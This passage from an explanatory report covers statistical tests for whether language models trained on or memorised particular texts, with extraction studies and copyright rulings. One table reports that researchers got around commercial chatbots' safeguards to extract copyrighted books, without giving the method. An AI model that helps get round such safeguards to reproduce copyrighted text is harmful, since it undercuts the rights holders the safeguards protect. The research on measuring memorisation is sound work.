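The marks were weaker with more training data but stronger in larger models. With 256 marked documents, as the training data grew to 12 billion tokens, the loss on the string rose in a 70-million-parameter model but hardly changed in a 410-million-parameter one. This suggests that marks could remain detectable in large commercial models, though the experiments were at a far smaller scale.

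Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted made-up sequences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Membership tests reached an AUC of 0.75 on long sequences repeated many times. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a test at an FPR of 0.1% would catch only 1.6% of such traps. Combining about 17 different traps would give an 80% chance of detection at the same FPR, if their scores were also independent and the distribution for unused traps were known.

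Zhang and colleagues note that the original proposal for traps didn't include a rank test or a limit on the false-positive rate. An owner can add both by drawing each trap at random from a recorded set of candidates.

### The order of a benchmark's questions

Some datasets already contain a random draw. The questions in a benchmark often have no natural order, so the published order is one of many that could have occurred. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model gives the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning every order was equally likely, and the model is independent of the dataset, the published order should rank no better on average than any shuffle.

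This is the rank test with orderings of the benchmark as the candidates. An owner who tries 999 shuffles can accuse the developer at an FPR of 0.1% if the model gives the published order a higher probability than every shuffle. To reach much lower p-values without billions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues split the benchmark into 50 blocks, shuffle within each block, and use a t-test on the published order's average advantage over the shuffles. The t-test's FPR is approximate, but the approximation improves with more blocks.

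They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and several shuffled benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions.

| Copies in the training data | Benchmarks | p-values from the block test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | below 0.0000000001 |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | too small for the computer to represent |

In a second experiment, the test detected some benchmarks that appeared twice in the training data and became reasonably reliable at about four copies. Rastogi and colleagues point out that it also works only if the developer kept many questions together in one training window. If the developer shuffled the questions first, the test would detect nothing.

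The guarantee fails if the published order wasn't random, for example because questions have serial numbers or similar questions sit next to each other. Oren and colleagues suspected a non-random order in at least 14 of the MMLU benchmark's test files. They excluded files that the test flagged on models that couldn't have trained on MMLU, and they acknowledge that the remaining results no longer amount to proof.

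Oren and colleagues applied the test to five public models. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the easier ARC questions, which they treat as borderline because at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the 38 comparisons they made. They recommend that anyone who releases a benchmark shuffle it first and say so, which would take almost no effort.

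### What the owner has to accept

Apart from the order test, these methods require the owner to act before publication, so they can't help an author whose book is already in print or a company whose data has already leaked. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, designed an audit for the second case. It compares a model's output with the owner's data in vocabulary and meaning, and they report that it works even after a developer has paraphrased the data. But its null hypothesis is that the developer used some independent dataset, and there is no random draw from which to calculate how closely an independent dataset could resemble the owner's.

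Developers may also remove the marks, deliberately or not. Deduplication can delete a string that appears in hundreds of documents. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly. According to the paper, ordinary quality filters are unlikely to catch traps that resemble human writing, but a developer who looks for the traps could remove them.

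In 2024, Huang, Gong and Reiter tried a range of countermeasures on image classifiers, and those that defeated their test also made the classifiers much less accurate. For example, adding noise to each training update could reduce detections from 20 out of 20 to one when the owner saw only the model's outputs and didn't know the correct labels, but accuracy fell from 74% to 64%. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Zonghao Huang, 2026) makes that result out of date by describing AcidWash, which cleans marked data so that detection is weaker but the resulting model is still useful. Such cleaning lowers the test's power but doesn't raise its FPR.

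Marks can damage the text as well. One of Wei and colleagues' methods replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. People can't see the change, but it splits ordinary words into unfamiliar tokens. When Rastogi and colleagues applied it to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 68.9 to 44.3. With STAMP's rewrites it was 66.3. Authors who reviewed STAMP versions of 40 of their own abstracts preferred four of the rewrites and accepted 24, but wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. A novelist would probably be less willing to publish a machine's rewrite.

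A positive result is evidence that the model was trained on the marked text, but it doesn't show where the developer got that text. If another website copied the publisher's page with the hidden identifier, the model may have learned the identifier from that copy. A publisher could narrow down the source by giving each licensee a differently marked copy.

### Weak tests with known error rates

Suppose a marked-text test catches 20% of cases at a proven FPR of 0.1%. A positive result multiplies the odds that the developer used the text by 200. Another test catches 90% of cases, but its FPR could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. A positive result from that test multiplies the odds by somewhere between 9 and 900, and a sceptical judge has reason to use the lower figure. (These rates are invented.)

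The first test is better for making an accusation, even though it misses four-fifths of genuine cases. Because it misses so many, a negative result is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use the text. If half of all cases are genuine, a negative result lowers the probability that the developer used the text from 50% to about 44%.

The second test is more useful for deciding where to look. Zhang and colleagues accept membership scores as a filter before a more demanding check. A publisher could score the unmarked text of its articles, pick the most suspicious ones, and run the rank test on their identifiers. The limit of k/N still holds as long as the identifiers played no part in the selection.

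## What counts as evidence that a model memorised a particular work?

A random string hidden in a publisher's article can show that a developer trained on the article, but not how much of it the model retained, which many copyright claims depend on. Researchers measure retention by comparing models trained with and without a text, or by trying to make one model reproduce the text. The two methods can give different results for the same text.

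### What one copy adds

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed scoring memorisation by how much a model's answer on an example depends on having trained on it. For a classifier, the score of an example x is

mem(x) = P[a model trained with x predicts its label] − P[a model trained without x predicts its label].

Researchers call this counterfactual memorisation. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a cat that someone has labelled "chair". A model trained on the picture may learn to call it a chair, but a model trained without it would not. If the two probabilities were 95% and 1%, the score would be 0.94. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat they might be 99% and 98%, a score of 0.01. (These figures are invented.)

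*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extends the definition to documents. Researchers train many models on random subsets of a dataset and measure how well each one predicts a given document. They then subtract the average score of the models trained without that document from the average score of the models trained with it. As with LiRA, the same models are used for every document.

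Two examples can have the same Feldman score even though one gives far better evidence of membership. Suppose a tester flags x as a training member whenever the model predicts its label. The test's TPR for x is the probability of a flag when x was in the training data, its FPR is the probability of a flag when x was left out, and Feldman's score is the TPR minus the FPR. A score of 0.1 could come from a TPR of 10.1% and an FPR of 0.1%, in which case a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 101. It could also come from rates of 60% and 50%, in which case a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

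A different problem is that near-copies can lower a memorised text's counterfactual score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each training text influenced a small language model's predictions on every other. Texts with near-duplicates had much lower counterfactual scores, even though the model could reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. If a thousand websites carry the same song lyrics, deleting one copy barely changes the model's predictions, so that copy scores close to zero even though the model can recite the song.

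### Verbatim and probabilistic extraction

Few people can retrain a large model, so most evidence about particular works comes from extraction. In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50. The model continues the text, always choosing the most probable next token. Extraction succeeds if the continuation matches the other 50 tokens exactly.

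Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures memorisation by how many attempts someone would need to extract a passage. The probability p that the model continues a prompt with the exact passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. The chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate p without generating any text.

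A model can have a high probability, p, of outputting a long passage exactly only if it is confident about nearly every token. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, p is only 0.5%. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found a 50-token quotation from *The Great Gatsby* for which one of Meta's early Llama models had a p of 35%, meaning it would output the exact quotation about once in every three attempts.

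The study counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. This 0.1% is not a false-positive rate, which the study had to measure separately.

### Could the output be chance?

Extraction works as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the text, and a false positive is a match produced by a model that did not. If such a model would give each of 50 tokens a probability of one half, its chance of producing all 50 in one attempt is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Its chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 attempts is about 10⁻¹⁰.

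However, the answer changes enormously with the probability per token and the length of the match.

| Probability of each token without training on the text | Chance of 10 tokens | Chance of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A match of ten moderately predictable tokens is about as likely by chance as a false positive at the usual 0.1% rate. A chance match of 50 tokens is much less likely in ordinary prose, but over 50 tokens of a standard copyright notice, or of a list that counts upwards, the average probability per token could easily exceed 95%.

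A prompt can also make a text predictable, most obviously by telling a chatbot to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues told a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and it reproduced both groups at the same rate. They then tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked on a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

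A model may also have memorised a famous text from a source other than the claimant's copy. The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ only rules out a match by luck. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the model saw a passage in reviews or on fan sites often enough to recite it. The chance of a match without training on the claimant's copy is then about 0.1%, and the 10⁻¹⁵ adds almost nothing to it.

### Control texts and control models

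An expert has to use a control to estimate what the probability per token would be if the model had not trained on the work, rather than assume a value. The control can be either comparable text that the model never saw or a comparable model that never saw the work.

Cooper and colleagues used control texts to measure how often a short match occurs without memorisation. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before OLMo 2's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it, and gave the 32-billion-parameter model 50 tokens of each. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the later ones, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction would therefore be expected from text the model had never seen. When the match had to cover the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single false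 positive turned out to be in the training data.

They also set thresholds on p to hold the FPR at about 0.1%. With the FPR subtracted, 2.6% of the 50-token passages showed memorisation, compared with 1.1% of the ten-token ones. The shorter test had produced ten times as many exact matches but identified fewer memorised passages. The TPR at a low FPR is a sensible measure here because the question is about a large population of similar passages. The split by date is a weakness, as it was in the benchmarks that Das and colleagues criticised, though small changes in style seem unlikely to account for exact matches of 50 tokens.

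For a single book, there is no such population to sample from. Cooper and colleagues paired four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, and used the highest p in each new book as the threshold for the old one. They first had to remove quotations from the new books, such as the repeated quotations of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*. With those removed, the thresholds for the largest model were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

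By this standard, the model had memorised 53% of *The Hunger Games* and 31% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Raising the threshold 100,000-fold lowered those shares only to 46% and 28%, so most of the evidence was far from borderline. Only one passage from *Killer Instinct* passed. These results have no FPR, because the threshold is just the highest value in one other book. A new book has also had less time than an old one to collect reviews, quotations and fan sites, so a threshold based on it may underestimate how predictable a famous book would be to a model that never trained on it.

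A control model trained on everything except the book would answer that objection. Liu and colleagues came close to this on a small scale by deleting sequences from the training data and retraining. For commercial-sized models, researchers have had to use a different model instead. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study used Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books. Given passages from Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced text in only four small areas. One was from the King James Bible and another from a speech by Barack Obama. Both are widely available online, so if Llama reproduces those lines, that is not evidence that it trained on Coates's book. But Phi 4 is smaller than Llama and had different training data, so its failure to reproduce the rest of the book doesn't prove that a Llama model trained without the book would fail too.

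The same study tested Llama models on books published after their training. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel, none of about 62,000 overlapping passages had a p as high as 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. So for this book, assuming a probability of one half per token, if anything, overstated how likely the models were to produce a passage by chance.

Counting alone supports only the much weaker claim that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.1%, because the passages overlap heavily and the novel contains only about 3,000 separate ones. The true rate for ordinary prose is probably far lower, since every passage fell short of the study's threshold by at least 12 orders of magnitude, but that conclusion depends on how such probabilities are distributed.

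*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends control experiments of this kind. It says that memorisation researchers tolerate misses more readily than false positives, a preference it traces to membership inference research, including the work of Carlini and colleagues. The preference makes sense when alleging that a model memorised a work, but it also means that published extraction figures are usually lower bounds on what a model memorised.

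### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors ran the 2025 study on 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. The team chose half of the 200 at random and the rest by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who had sued Meta. For each book, they moved a 100-token window along the text and recorded how much of the book lay in passages with a p above some threshold.

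The next table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a case against Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
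| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

*Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all these models, but this method recovers almost none of it from any of them. Most of the 200 books gave similar results in most of the models, and even *Harry Potter* was hardly extractable from Pythia. A court therefore can't infer much about whether a model memorised a book from the fact that it was trained on it.

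Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book from the opening words. Yet only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 could be extracted from the same model. A defendant could truthfully cite that average, but it would not help a judge decide a claim about *1984*.

Prompt length also affects how much text can be extracted. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low figure may therefore be due more to the test than to how little the model memorised.

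*Beloved* also shows how quotations can mislead. The seven largest models, from several developers, had all memorised the same two passages of the novel, and both contain lines that many websites quote. Someone who tested only those passages might conclude that every developer had trained on the whole book. Extraction from all parts of a book is much better evidence, because no ordinary website quotes every page. Even then, the developer could have found the complete text in a collection other than Books3, and the researchers acknowledge that extraction can't identify the source.

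### Books in commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, and their makers don't usually release the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They measured the share of a book that each one reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. These are the highest results for the first Harry Potter book.

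| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues tried 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They recovered nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the settings varied between models, so they warn against using the figures to rank the developers. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results don't show what the current ones would do.

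No one could calculate p for these systems, because they returned text without usable probabilities. This hardly matters when a system reproduces a nearly complete novel, since chance is not a serious explanation. GPT-4.1's low result of 4% is harder to interpret, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The result may reflect its safeguards more than its memorisation.

Researchers also have to make sure that a chatbot is producing text without looking it up. A chatbot connected to a search engine may copy an article it has just found, and its output is then not evidence that the model was trained on that article.

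Researchers already disagree about counting shorter matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 study, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. The study counted matches of only five words, whereas researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pooled matches from 100 outputs per excerpt, which for a typical book means generating about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts included detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may have given away some of the wording.

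Pooling makes chance matches almost inevitable. If a phrase such as "two cups on the table" has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any given output, it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 outputs. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* had no control experiment to show how much of the 85–90% came from chance matches. Cooper accepts that the study also found genuine extraction, including some matches hundreds of words long, but can't tell from the published details whether the headline claims are exaggerated or mostly wrong. He went public because people involved in copyright lawsuits, or considering them, had told him they wanted to cite the study.

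### What courts have relied on

Copyright cases raise separate questions about copying for training, copies inside the model and copies in its output. Each needs different evidence. More than a hundred lawsuits were pending in 2026 according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. (Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented defendants in several of them, including *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*.)

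In *Bartz*, the judge held in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, but treated how Anthropic had obtained many of its books as a separate issue. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the judge found Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated books, and that the company settled for $1.5 billion. The judge could rely on documents and admissions, so a membership test would have added nothing, and failure to extract the books from the model would not have helped Anthropic.

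Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not demonstrate substantial extraction of their works, and that the courts noted this in both judgments. In *Kadrey*, the lack of such evidence was a poor guide to what Meta's models contained. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorised *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, one of the plaintiffs. The model had barely memorised most of the other plaintiffs' books, including Kadrey's. Because memorisation of one author's work is weak evidence of memorisation of another's, their 2025 study suggests that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation.

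The Munich Regional Court went further than the American courts in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that both the outputs and the memorised lyrics in the model were infringing copies. In its press release, it explained that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Extraction tests rely on the same reasoning, but the court did not calculate a probability or an FPR. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so the outputs could not have shown which copy OpenAI used, but GEMA did not need to show that to prove that the model had retained the words. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

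A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store or reproduce them. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and about copyright in the outputs, so the judge did not have to decide whether the model had memorised any particular photograph. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026.

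The Munich court kept to its position on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an AI music company, over six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges had heard some of the academic research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which still stores a picture or recording, though imperfectly. They reasoned that if the original comes out of the model, the model must contain a copy. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno has to pay damages.

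Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the European Union's highest court, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026 in what McDermott (2026), in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*, calls the first case on generative AI to reach the court. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, Szpunar suggested that Google could be liable if its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright in news articles. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when he gave it. A claim that an answer infringes copyright doesn't require proof of memorisation, since the answer can infringe wherever the chatbot found the text.

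American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a book. Lemley and Cooper expect them to say that it is one only if the book is easy to extract, although they consider this an unsatisfactory policy. Under that test, the number of attempts needed to extract the book would matter more than the false-positive rate. If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing a passage on each attempt, that can be strong scientific evidence that it memorised the passage. Yet someone making a thousand attempts a second would need several times the age of the universe to have a good chance of extracting it.

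### Error rates in privacy law and expert evidence

Data-protection authorities have a different reason to care about memorisation. European data-protection law does not apply to a model that is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out the test for anonymity in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The test takes into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

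The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no number. Regulators must judge each model separately, partly on how well it resists known attacks, including membership inference and the regurgitation of training data. A developer could submit a TPR at 0.1% FPR as part of that evidence. But the opinion concerns the risk to the people in the data, and the average could be low even if an attacker could identify a few patients almost every time.

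In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a method's "known or potential" rate of error among the factors for judges to consider when deciding whether to admit scientific testimony. Other factors include whether other scientists have tested, reviewed and accepted the method. The Court set no maximum error rate and described the inquiry as flexible, so a judge may admit a method with a fairly high error rate or exclude one whose rate is unknown. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert witnesses has expressly required whoever offers the testimony to show that it more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

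None of these judgments, opinions or rules sets a numerical false-positive rate. The usual standard in an American civil case, that a claim is more likely true than false, refers to the probability that the claim is true given all the evidence, which is different from a false-positive rate.

An expert could give the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert* precisely for a random string recorded in advance, but not for one novel's membership score when the training data is secret. If the model recites a chapter, the expert could show how much higher a probability the model assigns to it than to any control text, and then list the other places where the developer might have found the chapter.
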